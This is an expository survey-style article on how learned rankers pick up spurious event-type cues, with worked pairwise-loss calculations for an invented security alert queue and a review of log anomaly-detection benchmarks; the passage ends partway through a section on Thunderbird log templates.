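# Spurious Event-Type Cues in Learned Rankers

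## What a learned ranker is and how an event type misleads it

A learned ranker is a model that scores each item in a collection so that people can deal with the items in order of score. The items may be alerts in a security team's queue, patients on a ward, documents that match a search, or steps in a program's log. Positives are items with the outcome sought (a real intrusion, a case of sepsis, the step that went wrong), and the rest are negatives. A ranker computes its scores from each item's record, which often consists largely of events, such as failed logins, antibiotic orders or error messages. An event's category is its event type.

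If one event type is easy for a model to detect and much more common in positives than in negatives, a ranker trained on that data can learn to rank any item containing it higher, even if the event does not help cause the outcome. Few studies look at rankers and event types together, and most of the evidence comes from related problems, including image classification, clinical risk scores and alert filtering.

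### Learning an order from labels

Training uses items with recorded outcomes. *Neural ranking models for document retrieval* (2021), a survey of search models, divides the methods by their training objective. A pointwise method fits each item's score to that item's own label, a pairwise method learns which of two items belongs higher, and a listwise method works on the whole set of competing items at once. In pairwise training, the model scores both items. If the item that belongs higher scores below the other, or only just above it, training adjusts the model to raise that item's score relative to the other's. Over many pairs, these adjustments determine which features raise a score and by how much. The best-known family of pairwise rankers began with RankNet. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, describes its successors, one of which won a track of Yahoo's learning-to-rank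 challenge that year.

A pair doesn't show why the positive belongs higher, so the ranker can learn to reward anything the positive has and the negative lacks. According to the survey, pairs also multiply labeling mistakes, because one wrong label produces many wrongly ordered pairs.

Bierma, Doak and Hudson, in *Learning to rank for alert triage*, proposed supervised ranking of security alerts as a remedy for alert desensitization, in which competent analysts see so many false alarms that they stop recognising the real ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, treats ordering the alert queue as a separate category and includes a system that learns triage from analysts' past actions.

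### Why the top of the list matters most

Analysts rarely reach the bottom of a queue. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, cite earlier work in which large organisations faced up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them. Their paper describes the ranker behind the incident queue in Microsoft Defender, a security product. They judge it by precision at K, the share of its first K incidents that experts, working through the same queue independently, also put in their own first K. The order within those K matters less to them than having the right incidents there. Across the queues of 1,000 customers, precision at K = 10 was 52.1% for ordering by severity label, 13.7% for ordering by time and 9.5% for a random draw. For the same reason, Rudin (2009), in *The P-Norm Push*, designed a ranking algorithm that has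 to do especially well near the top and only adequately further down.

The Defender ranker also gives some idea of how much a few event types can distort the top of a queue. It doesn't learn from labels, so the distortion comes from its formula rather than a learned correlation, but the effect on analysts is much the same. The ranker adds up the components of an incident (detection rules, attack techniques, affected assets) and weights each by its rarity across customers. Rare components aren't necessarily urgent, though, and some customers' own rules attach rare attack-technique tags to noisy, harmless alerts. When Microsoft's researchers added hand-set multipliers, mainly to reduce the weight of components they knew to be of little value, precision at 10 rose from 78.6% to 90.3%.

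A false alarm does more harm when analysts can't get through their whole queue. *REFINE* (2026), a study of automatic dismissal of false alarms, treats a missed threat as much worse than a false alarm the system fails to close, because the first leaves an intrusion running while the second merely stays with the human analysts. It therefore requires the system to miss no threats, and maximises accuracy only under that constraint. This reasoning holds if the analysts eventually review every alert in the queue. If they don't, a false alarm near the top can cause them to miss a threat lower down by taking the time they needed to investigate it. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, assume that analysts can't review everything, and limit the share of harmless alerts among those the system escalates.

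### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

The standard example is a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land, so the classifier can score well by recognising the background, but it then fails on a landbird by a lake. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, use this example to define terms that researchers had long used loosely. An input feature is relevant to a task if the intended kind of solution would use it. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, and a trained model has a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The data may therefore contain a spurious correlation without the model learning a shortcut.

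They trace spurious correlations to two origins. World-induced correlations exist in reality. For example, waterbirds spend more time near water, and a perfectly representative set of photographs would show it. Sampling-induced correlations come from how the data was collected. If every waterbird picture in a collection has a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does, the signature predicts the label only in that collection. Collecting more data the same way removes neither kind.

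Which features are relevant depends on the task. Someone sorting birds by habitat, for example, would rightly use the background. For events, a core feature is linked to the outcome through the process that produces the outcome, so the link persists when conditions change. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but is causally irrelevant to the outcome. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, instead call a feature spurious if, once the core feature is known, it still carries information about the target during training but none in deployment. The two definitions differ on a causally irrelevant cue whose correlation never changes, which is spurious under the causal definition but not under Tanaka and colleagues' definition.

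### How an event type comes to accompany the positives

Three sources of correlation matter for event types: a common cause, selective labelling, and events that result from the outcome or from somebody's suspicion of it. More than one of these can contribute to a single event type's correlation.

A confounder is a common cause of both the event and the outcome. In the bird example, the bird's build and abilities determine both where it lives and which class it belongs to. In a security log, the confounder could be a server's exposure to the internet. Bots try guessed passwords on the exposed server, and intruders get in through an unpatched program, so failed logins accompany intrusions even though no guess succeeded.

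Selective labelling arises because people investigate what looks alarming. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the problem in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases the defendant. A model trained on such outcomes estimates the risk of cases that a human already thought likely, not of cases in general (De-Arteaga et al., 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*). Evaluation suffers too, because the test data come from the same human decisions that the model is meant to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

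The direction of the error for an event type depends on how the archive treats cases nobody opened. Suppose analysts open every case with a burst of failed logins and one in ten of the others, and the archive files all unopened cases as harmless. Incidents with a burst are then ten times as likely as other incidents to be recorded as incidents, even if bursts and incidents are unrelated. If the archive leaves out unopened cases, the bias can run the other way, because analysts opened the cases without a burst for some other, perhaps better, reason.

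Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, worked out this second variant for heart patients. Doctors confirm an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle, with an invasive test, and some forms of it leave no trace on an electrocardiogram (ECG). A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually gets the test only when something the model has no access to, such as symptoms or a blood value, worries the doctor. For any given ECG, the odds of hidden disease among tested patients equal the odds in the whole population multiplied by a/b, where a is the chance that a patient with hidden disease is tested and b is the chance that a patient without it is tested. In their most selective simulation, this ratio is about 6 for the least suspicious ECG and exactly 1 for the most suspicious. A normal ECG therefore appears to predict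 hidden disease, and a model trained on tested patients can learn to rank normal ECGs too high.

Their hospital data fit the mechanism. The measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn positive scores above a randomly drawn negative, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance. Three ECG models trained to predict a stent or bypass operation reached 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but only 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients. The two sets of figures use different outcomes because nobody knows the state of an untested patient's arteries, so the second set substitutes serious cardiac events within 30 days. This difference could explain part of the fall. It explains less well why models trained on the forms of disease visible on an ECG kept an AUC of 0.680 to 0.709 while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG unchanged, dropped to 0.310. The odds formula applies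 here even though an ECG is not an event type, because it holds for any input that affects who gets tested.

A related distortion appears when the recorded label is a proxy for the outcome of interest. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) consider models that predict arrest as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same arrest record, the one in the more heavily policed district has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to build up that record. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again, so adding the district to the model improves its predictions of arrests and can worsen its predictions of crimes. They show that this happens when the district's own effect on behaviour is weak. They had to simulate the crimes because no dataset records them all. A security team that trains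 on its own escalations has the same problem with any event type that prompts an escalation.

In the remaining route, a model predicts an event from its later effect. Steinmann and colleagues give the chain A → B → C, in which a model can predict B from C, and warn that such predictions stop being reliable after an intervention in the chain. Some effects are better guides than others. A fever is an effect of infection and belongs to the disease process, but an event that records someone's reaction is more fragile because it changes with staff, rules and habits. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 common laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of them, the presence of an order was associated with three-year survival, regardless of the result. The order does not itself shorten a patient's life, but it records that a clinician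 was worried or was following a routine.

Alert data can have the same circularity. In the 74,909 alerts that Ghifiardi and Rachman studied, the category assigned by the monitoring software predicted the analysts' verdicts with an AUC of 0.995, compared with 0.830 for the next best feature. They warn that the vendor or the team may have tuned the categories on earlier verdicts, in which case the feature would partly reproduce the analysts' own opinions. The 0.995 figure needs some caution because their logistic regression reached only 0.798 with the category among its seven inputs, and a regression with so strong an input should come close to that figure.

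### Irrelevant to the outcome but useful for prediction

A spurious cue can still be useful. In the Boston data, the timing of test orders predicted survival more accurately than the test results did for 118 of 174 tests. *Predicting Adverse Outcomes for Febrile Patients in the Emergency Department* describes a model that uses only the list of tests ordered, without results, vital signs or demographics, and its findings suggest that this list alone can indicate a patient's prognosis. Such a model may be sensible in an emergency department, where results arrive late. The cue helps as long as doctors keep ordering tests in the same way.

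Tanaka and colleagues measured what happens when a correlation of this kind ends. Their models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they encounter, so stretching the scale of the values doesn't change their behaviour, but it does change many of the features the model receives. A model with all the features explained 85% of the variation in the target on the original problems (R² = 0.85), but only 23% on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot change scored 0.45 on both. The extra features therefore raised R² by 0.40 while their correlation lasted and lowered it by 0.22 afterwards. These models perform regression rather than rank events, and the sizes will differ elsewhere, but choosing between them by testing on data of the original kind would have led to the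 worse model for the new conditions. Such a difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on is called a distribution shift.

### A security queue with 10,000 cases

In an invented example, a company's security queue holds 10,000 cases, of which 1,000 are incidents. One event type, a burst of failed logins, is salient but has no part in causing incidents. It occurs in 90% of incidents and 10% of the other cases. The other event type is a new outbound connection from a service account, which programs use and people normally do not. This is the core feature because it is part of how the intruders work. It occurs in 80% of incidents and 5% of the other cases.

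The burst and the connection are independent given the label. Among incidents, a case with the burst is no more likely to have the connection than a case without it, and the same is true among the other cases. We can therefore calculate each count by multiplying. For example, 90% of 80% of 1,000 incidents is 720.

| Events in the case | Incidents | Other cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Burst of failed logins and new connection | 720 | 45 |
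| Burst of failed logins only | 180 | 855 |
| New connection only | 80 | 405 |
| Neither | 20 | 7,695 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 |

Across the whole queue, the two events are correlated. The connection occurs in 42.5% of the cases with a burst and in about 6% of those without, only because both events are common in incidents. Either event looks like a good lead because half of the 1,800 cases with a burst are incidents, as are 64% of the 1,250 cases with the connection.

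The burst is misleading in 1,000 cases, a tenth of the queue. It is missing from 100 incidents and present in 900 non-incidents. These cases are called bias-conflicting because they break the training pattern. For a pairwise ranker, they would be scattered among nine million pairs, each made up of an incident and a non-incident. If an analyst mistakenly marked one non-incident as an incident, that case would be on the wrong side of 8,999 pairs.

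The percentages for the burst can also change even if the attackers' methods stay the same. A backup program that retries an expired password all night could raise the 10% among harmless cases within a day, without changing the figures for the connection. The eight counts are enough to calculate the weights a ranker learns for the two events and its AUC with and without the burst.

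## Why training favours the salient event type

A pairwise ranker starts training with no preference between events, and each training pair shifts its weights a little. In the security queue, training ends with a slightly larger weight on the burst of failed logins than on the new outbound connection, although only the connection is part of the intruders' method.

### The pairwise loss and its gradient

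The most common pairwise loss is the logistic loss. If the ranker gives the positive in a pair the score s⁺ and the negative the score s⁻, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−(s⁺ − s⁻))).

The loss is close to zero when the positive scores far above the negative, and it grows steadily as the positive falls below the negative. Reward models, which are rankers trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, commonly use the same loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes their training as logistic regression on reward differences. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change it.

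Suppose the ranker is linear and adds a weight w_b to a case's score if the case has the burst and a weight w_c if it has the connection. Training by gradient descent changes each weight in small steps that reduce the loss. For a single pair, the step in w_b is proportional to

(b⁺ − b⁻) / (1 + exp(s⁺ − s⁻)),

where b⁺ is 1 if the positive has the burst and 0 if it doesn't, and b⁻ is the same for the negative. The numerator determines the direction. A pair raises w_b if only the positive has the burst, lowers it if only the negative does, and otherwise leaves it alone. The denominator determines the size of the step, which is half the numerator when the scores are equal and shrinks towards zero as the positive pulls ahead.

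At the start, both weights are zero and all scores are equal. The burst occurs in 90% of incidents and 10% of other cases, so the mean gradient for its weight has magnitude (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.40. For the connection, the magnitude is (0.8 − 0.05)/2 = 0.375. The burst's weight therefore grows slightly faster from the first step. This calculation depends only on the frequencies, regardless of which event belongs to the attack.

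### The weights at the end of training

Training stops changing a weight when the pairs that raise it balance the pairs that lower it. In 7.29 million of the queue's nine million pairs, only the incident has the burst, and in 90,000 only the non-incident does, a ratio of 81 to 1. Under the logistic loss, a difference in scores represents the log odds that the higher-scoring case is the positive one, so the best weight for the burst is ln 81 = 4.39. For the connection, the counts are 6.84 million and 90,000, a ratio of 76 to 1, so the best weight is ln 76 = 4.33. These two weights are exactly optimal together because the events are independent given the label, so their log odds add.

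| Events in the case | Score | Cases | Incidents | Share of incidents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | 8.72 | 765 | 720 | 94.1% |
| Burst only | 4.39 | 1,035 | 180 | 17.4% |
| Connection only | 4.33 | 485 | 80 | 16.5% |
| Neither | 0 | 7,715 | 20 | 0.3% |

An incident with only the connection ranks below a harmless case with only the burst. In total, 1,800 cases, 900 of them harmless, rank above the 80 incidents whose only evidence is the connection. An analyst who can open 1,500 cases would reach none of those 80 incidents.

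Even so, the ranker's ordering is correct for its training data, where a case with only the burst is slightly more likely to be an incident. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* proves that no scoring function has a better ROC curve (the share of positives found at each rate of false alarms) than one that orders items by their probability of being positive. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) proves the corresponding result for AUC. The choice of loss is not the problem either. According to *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (2012), minimising the pairwise logistic loss leads to the best AUC given enough data and a flexible enough model, whereas the hinge loss, a common alternative, lacks this guarantee.

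The AUC of the learned order is 0.9675, compared with 0.875 for a ranker that uses the connection alone. Placing the connection-only cases above the burst-only cases would give 0.9670. The difference is small because the two orders differ only on the 141,300 pairs that compare a burst-only case with a connection-only case. The incident has the burst in 72,900 of these pairs and the connection in 68,400. The ranking of the 80 incidents therefore depends on a surplus of 4,500 pairs out of nine million. If 53 more harmless cases had a burst, spread evenly over those with and without the connection, placing the connection-only cases higher would give the better AUC.

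### More data of the same kind

In random samples of 10,000 cases with the same percentages, the estimated weights vary enough that the connection gets the larger weight in roughly a third of samples, but with a million cases the burst would almost always get the larger weight.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for language models in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They study direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They find that the model would rely on spurious features even with unlimited data from the same distribution.

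In a follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) restate the two mechanisms behind this. In the first, the preferred answer has more of the spurious feature on average, so the feature predicts the winner directly. In the second, which they call leakage, differences in the spurious feature correlate with differences in the core features, so they gain some of the core features' predictive power. The burst is predictive even without leakage, because among pairs whose two cases match on the connection, it favours the incident 81 times as often as the other case.

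Their theory most closely fits a linear ranker over events. It assumes a score that is a weighted sum of fixed features and a logistic loss on the difference between two scores, as in the queue. But it also assumes that preferences depend only on the core features, which is false here because a fifth of the incidents lack the connection and the burst helps to find them. The burst would therefore keep its weight even if the model had learned everything it could from the connection.

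### Simplicity bias and availability

So far, the ranker relies on the burst only as much as its training data justify. Neural networks can rely on it more because of simplicity bias, their tendency to learn simple functions of the input rather than complicated ones. For example, a network may rely on a feature that is linearly related to the label and neglect a more predictive one that requires a nonlinear transformation.

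In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily the model can extract it from the input. They built synthetic datasets from two hidden features, a core feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more predictive. They then made the shortcut more available by enlarging its contribution to the input.

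Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would have used the shortcut to some extent, so Hermann and colleagues counted only reliance beyond that level as bias. When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one, and with enough extra availability they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Bias also increased with network depth. In an image version, a standard image network relied too much on the colour of a large circle and too little on that of a smaller square, even though the square's colour predicted the label better.

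Linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias. The mathematical analysis is consistent with this, though it applies to very wide two-layer networks and relies on approximations. The linear ranker in the queue has no shortcut bias by this measure, because its order is the ideal one for its training data, but it would still fail if the correlation ended.

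Availability matters more when the record contains counts. Suppose the input for a burst is the number of failed logins, always 50, instead of 1. The initial gradient on its weight then has magnitude 20 instead of 0.40, and each unit of weight adds 50 points to the score, so the burst's contribution to the score initially grows 2,500 times as fast. If training continues to the end, a linear ranker learns a weight of 0.088 for the burst and produces the same order as before. If training stops early, the ranker may have learned little except the burst. Repetition has a similar effect, for instance when one burst also generates a lockout event and a password warning.

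Rescaling the counts removes the first problem but not the second. It has no effect on boosted decision trees, such as LambdaMART, because they split each count at a threshold. Hermann and colleagues didn't study trees, so their results give little indication of how tree-based rankers treat available events.

### A core signal made of two events

A core signal is harder to learn when no single event carries it. Suppose an intrusion shows up either as a new connection without an approved change or as an approved change without the connection it should have produced. Neither event predicts anything on its own, so the ranker has to learn that the presence of exactly one of them indicates an intrusion, a relationship called exclusive or (XOR).

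LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed how a network learns such a signal when an easier cue is available. Each input is a long list of values, each either +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two values. The third value matches the label except in a fraction λ of the items, the bias-conflicting ones, and the remaining values are noise. They trained a network with one hidden layer by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of data.

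At first, the spurious feature and the signal both grow exponentially, but the spurious feature has a large head start. Soon the network's predictions depend entirely on the spurious feature. The network then scores most items correctly by a wide margin, so they contribute little to the gradient and the signal almost stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy approaches 100% on items that follow the cue and 0% on items that contradict it. This happens with roughly the amount of data that would have been enough to learn the signal without the cue.

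In the queue, if the burst had already reached its full weight of 4.39 while the connection's weight was still zero, the mean pull on the connection would be about 0.082 rather than 0.375, because the 81% of pairs in which only the incident has the burst would contribute almost nothing. For a linear ranker, this only delays learning, since the remaining pull is still positive and the connection's weight eventually reaches its optimum. In the XOR network, the signal develops more slowly to begin with, and the loss of gradient can keep it from developing at all.

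The proof requires the bias-conflicting share to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and an idealised analysis of a single unit. In a simulated run with 100 inputs and a share of 10%, the same share as the burst's exceptions in the queue, the signal remained strongly suppressed. With larger shares, several units began to learn the signal around step 500, while other units kept the spurious feature. In the idealised analysis, the signal always overtakes the spurious feature eventually, but their formula implies that the signal grows less than a quarter as fast at a share of 1% as at 10%.

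The first part of the queue example doesn't meet these conditions, since the connection is as simple a feature as the burst. The theory is more relevant to neural rankers that must recognise combinations or sequences of events. Even for those rankers it is only suggestive, because it covers equally common labels, independent noise and a loss on individual items rather than pairs. Event logs are usually unbalanced, and their events tend to occur together.

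### Penalties on large weights

Developers often add a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the model's squared weights to the training loss, to keep the model from fitting noise. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) show in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that this penalty can make a model rely on a spurious feature it would otherwise ignore. They measure this reliance by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one and checking whether the model's output still varies with the original label.

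In their setting, the label depends only on the core feature and random noise, so linear regression without a penalty does not, on average, rely on the spurious feature. A penalty is larger for one large weight than for two moderate ones, so the model shifts some of the weight onto any feature correlated with the core. With two standardised features and a correlation of 0.8, a penalty of 0.1 changes the ideal weights from 1 and 0 to 0.81 and 0.14. A very strong penalty shrinks both weights towards zero, which reduces reliance on the spurious feature again.

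A mild penalty also improves predictions on new data of the same kind. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data relative to the number of inputs, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in the range where reliance on the spurious feature still increases as the penalty grows. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out data from the same source will therefore choose a model that relies to some extent on the spurious feature.

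Bombari and Mondelli extend the result to random-feature models, which pass the input through a large layer of fixed random units and train only the final weights. When such a model has many more units than training examples, it behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty, even if the developer adds no penalty. This may help explain why, in their experiments, a two-layer neural network relied on the spurious feature with almost no explicit penalty.

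The proofs assume squared loss and, for the main results on linear regression, normally distributed inputs, while event counts are whole numbers with many zeros. More importantly, the spurious feature in the proofs adds nothing once the core feature is known. The burst does add something, so removing the penalty would leave its weight at ln 81. The proofs fit a ranker whose record of core events is nearly complete, where the penalty might be the main reason a redundant event type gets any weight.

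### Shortcuts as patterns that networks learn quickly

Another analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one item changes the model's output for another. For very wide networks, the kernel stays constant during training. The network's output can then be split into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that determines how fast the network learns it.

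In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) applied this method to linear networks trained on clustered data. Most items belong to clusters that share the shortcut, and a small minority belong to bias-conflicting clusters. They found that patterns associated with the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. If items vary within their clusters, these patterns also have more influence on the output after training.

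A linear model that scores each case learns two patterns from the security queue. The pattern with the larger eigenvalue is a weighted sum of the two events, with weights of 0.82 on the burst and 0.57 on the connection. The other is the contrast between them, with weights of -0.57 on the burst and 0.82 on the connection. The model learns the first pattern about 3.3 times as fast as the second, so it soon separates cases with events from cases without, but takes longer to learn how much each event contributes.

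Lim and colleagues' results also cast doubt on earlier researchers' claim that a main cause of shortcut learning is the tendency of logistic training to widen the margin between classes. They considered a penalty on large outputs, which counteracts this tendency. As the penalty grows stronger, the decision boundary approaches that of a network trained on squared loss, which the dominant clusters still influence. Controlling the margin alone may therefore leave the shortcut in place.

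They tested the idea on a larger image network with photographs of birds and of celebrities. In both datasets, the shortcut label matched the network's fast-learning patterns better than the true label did. The shortcut labels also agreed better with the network's predictions, but that finding is less informative because they had identified those labels by inspecting the predictions.

The analysis of linear networks assumes bell-shaped clusters, and its results for after training also assume squared loss. Event counts rarely form such clusters, but the link between common patterns and fast learning does not depend on the clusters' shape, as the calculation for the queue illustrates. The link should carry over to linear models that score each case on its own. A pairwise ranker learns from differences between cases, so its patterns would be different.

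### Earlier experiments with words and rare patterns

Words are perhaps the closest analogue to event types in this literature, because a document contains words much as a case contains events. In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) examined Chinese language models that judge whether two questions match. They called a word biased if it occurred in at least three training examples and at least 80% of those had the same label. One such word, meaning "handy", occurred in 35 examples, 33 of which were matches. About 41% of the 238,766 training examples contained a biased word.

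When Du and colleagues placed the examples with biased words first, the training loss fell faster than with a random order. The trained models also gave these words more influence than randomly chosen ones. The effect on predictions was less consistent. When a biased word associated with matches had the greatest influence, the models' tendency to predict a match rose by 26% on average on one test set but barely changed on another. Their definition of a biased word is also generous, because if both labels were equally common, a word that occurs three times would have the same label every time in a quarter of cases by chance.

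These models classify pairs of sentences and don't rank items in a queue. Still, the study shows that language models can learn from discrete items in much the way the theory predicts for salient events. It doesn't establish how often this happens with event logs, which usually have far fewer event types than a language has words.

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, asked how few training examples a network needs to learn a spurious correlation. They added an artificial pattern to a few training images from one class, then measured how much adding it to test images raised the predicted probability of that class. When the pattern was strong random noise, one to three altered images among 50,000 or more were enough to raise the probability clearly. Small, localised patterns generally had less effect. Accuracy on ordinary test images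 hardly changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

A linear ranker can learn a rare event type for the simpler reason that no training pair opposes it. If an event occurs in one of the 1,000 incidents and in none of the other cases, the initial pull on its weight is only 0.0005, but without a penalty the weight keeps growing throughout training. Yang and colleagues found that a penalty on squared weights reduced this effect in their networks. Bombari and Mondelli's result suggests the opposite effect for a common feature that duplicates the core signal, so the same penalty can restrain a rare event type while moving weight onto a frequent one.

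## How far event types alone predict the label in log benchmarks

A ranker can learn a salient event type only if the training data contain one. Public system logs give some idea of how common such event types are, because several groups have measured how well event types alone predict the label. Most of this work concerns anomaly detection, in which a model scores log lines, or groups of lines, by how abnormal they look. Many detectors train only on normal records, not on pairs of positives and negatives, so the results are better evidence about the data than about how a ranker would learn from them.

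### From log lines to event types

A program usually writes a log line by filling in the blanks in a fixed sentence, called a template. A parser separates the template, which is the event type, from the words that fill the blanks, which are its attributes. *A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data* (Wittkopp, Wiesner et al., 2021) gives the example of "Start mail service at node wally001" and "Start printer service at node wally005", which share the template "Start … service at node …".

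Much of the literature uses four log collections. HDFS comes from a distributed file system, BGL from the BlueGene/L supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Thunderbird and Spirit from two supercomputers at Sandia National Laboratories. In HDFS, all the lines about one block of stored data form a sequence, which averages 19 lines. The supercomputer logs have no obvious unit like this, so researchers group the lines by machine, by time period or into sequences of a fixed number of lines.

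The number of event types depends on the parser. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) counts 2,746 types in BGL, while Wittkopp and colleagues' parser produced 850. A parser that puts a failure message and a harmless one in the same type removes a cue that another parser would preserve.

*Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang, 2026) distinguishes data sets with a label on every line from those with one label per sequence. Experts labelled the three supercomputer logs line by line, whereas HDFS has one label per block. Researchers who group labelled lines into windows therefore need a rule for labelling each window. *Try with Simpler* (2023), an evaluation of a simple statistical detector, counts a sequence as anomalous if it contains at least one anomalous line. The grouping also changes how common anomalies are.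 In *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022), 10% of BGL's 100-line windows are anomalous, compared with 18% of hourly windows and 45% of sessions.

This rule matters for rankers because a window is an item made of events. If experts mark every line with a certain template as anomalous, any window that contains the template is positive, so the event type determines the label.

### Simple rules on BGL and HDFS

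Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger audited six public log data sets in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (posted 2023, published 2024). They concluded that most of the anomalies are not directly related to the order of events, and that simple techniques are enough for high detection rates. The detailed results are in their code repository, *anomaly detection log datasets*.

The results use F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are anomalous) and recall (the share of anomalies that the detector flags). With TP correctly flagged anomalies, FP false alarms and FN missed anomalies,

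F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

On BGL, the audit's script drew a random 1% of the normal lines and listed their event types. It then flagged every remaining line whose type wasn't on the list. This rule found 348,532 of the 348,698 anomalous lines and raised 4,912 false alarms among 4.36 million normal lines.

On HDFS, the script applied the same rule to whole blocks and compared it with other simple rules, again training on 1% of the normal data. A rule that flags blocks is a ranker with only two scores, so we can also calculate its AUC from the published counts.

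| Data and rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC of the flag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BGL lines: unseen event type | 98.6% | 99.95% | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| HDFS blocks: unseen event type | 98.5% | 36.0% | 0.527 | 0.680 |
| HDFS blocks: unusual length | 99.1% | 37.0% | 0.539 | 0.685 |
| HDFS blocks: unusual runs of three events | 82.8% | 93.3% | 0.877 | 0.964 |
| HDFS blocks: unusual event counts | 92.4% | 99.0% | 0.956 | 0.994 |

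The unseen-type rule fails on HDFS because the most common anomalous sequence contains no new event types. It consists of two events that also begin many normal sequences, but the most common normal sequence has 22 events. The anomalous block is distinguished by the events it lacks, which can be detected by counting how often each event type occurs. A learned ranker could detect this too by giving negative weights to the events that normal blocks contain.

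The counting rule compares a block's event counts with those of the normal training blocks and flags the block if none is close enough. The method reached an F1 of 0.989 on another version of HDFS in *count vector clustering*, a related repository by Landauer and colleagues, compared with 0.951 for a method based on short runs of events.

Counts are so informative in HDFS because few combinations exist. The audit found only 666 different sets of counts among 575,061 blocks, and only nine of these occur in both normal and anomalous blocks. A table that recorded the usual label for each set would therefore misclassify at most 230 blocks. This table would be tested on the same blocks used to build it, but the result shows how little the order of events could add. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* reports that 99.96% of HDFS blocks have the same counts as another block,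 and 88.86% of BGL's 100-line windows have the same counts as another window. After a random split, many test examples are therefore likely to have the same counts as a training example.

Published neural networks score in the same range. According to Nyyssölä and colleagues, LogAnomaly reached an F1 of 0.96 on BGL and 0.95 on HDFS, while AutoLog reached 0.95 and 0.97. The studies prepared and split the data differently, so small differences between these scores and the audit's mean little.

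### When a detector misses an obvious event type

An event type can predict the label almost perfectly and still be of little use to a particular detector. Nyyssölä and colleagues tested four fast detectors on seven data sets, with the log text represented as words, three-letter strings or event types. The detectors' mean AUC on BGL was only 0.658. The out-of-vocabulary detector resembles the audit's rule because it counts terms that did not occur in training. It works only if the training data contain no anomalies, because any terms in those anomalies would then count as known. When the researchers left anomalies in, its AUC was often exactly 0.5.

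Removing anomalies from the training data raised the mean F1 over all detectors and data sets from 0.557 to 0.653. The audit's 0.993 on BGL also depends on a clean sample of normal lines, which requires either labels or a known period when the machine worked properly. A supervised ranker already has labels, so the low average for unsupervised detectors doesn't suggest that the ranker would fail to use the event types.

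The split between training and test data also affects supervised models more than unsupervised ones. Nyyssölä and colleagues found that shuffling the records before splitting them produced unrealistically good results for a supervised model, but not for their unsupervised detectors in the same setup. Shuffling lets a model train on event types that first appear late in the log. In a chronological split, the proportion of anomalies can also differ between the training and test data. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* shows that 48.5% of Spirit's 100-line windows were anomalous in the training data, but only 3.5% in the test data.

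### One message accounts for most of Thunderbird

Wittkopp and colleagues measured the link between templates and labels directly. For each template t, they calculated

α(t) = A / (A + N),

where A is the number of anomalous lines with that template and N the number of normal ones. A score of 1 means that the template occurs only in anomalous lines. They calculated similar scores for a line's attributes and for its context, which they defined as the set of templates in the ten preceding lines.

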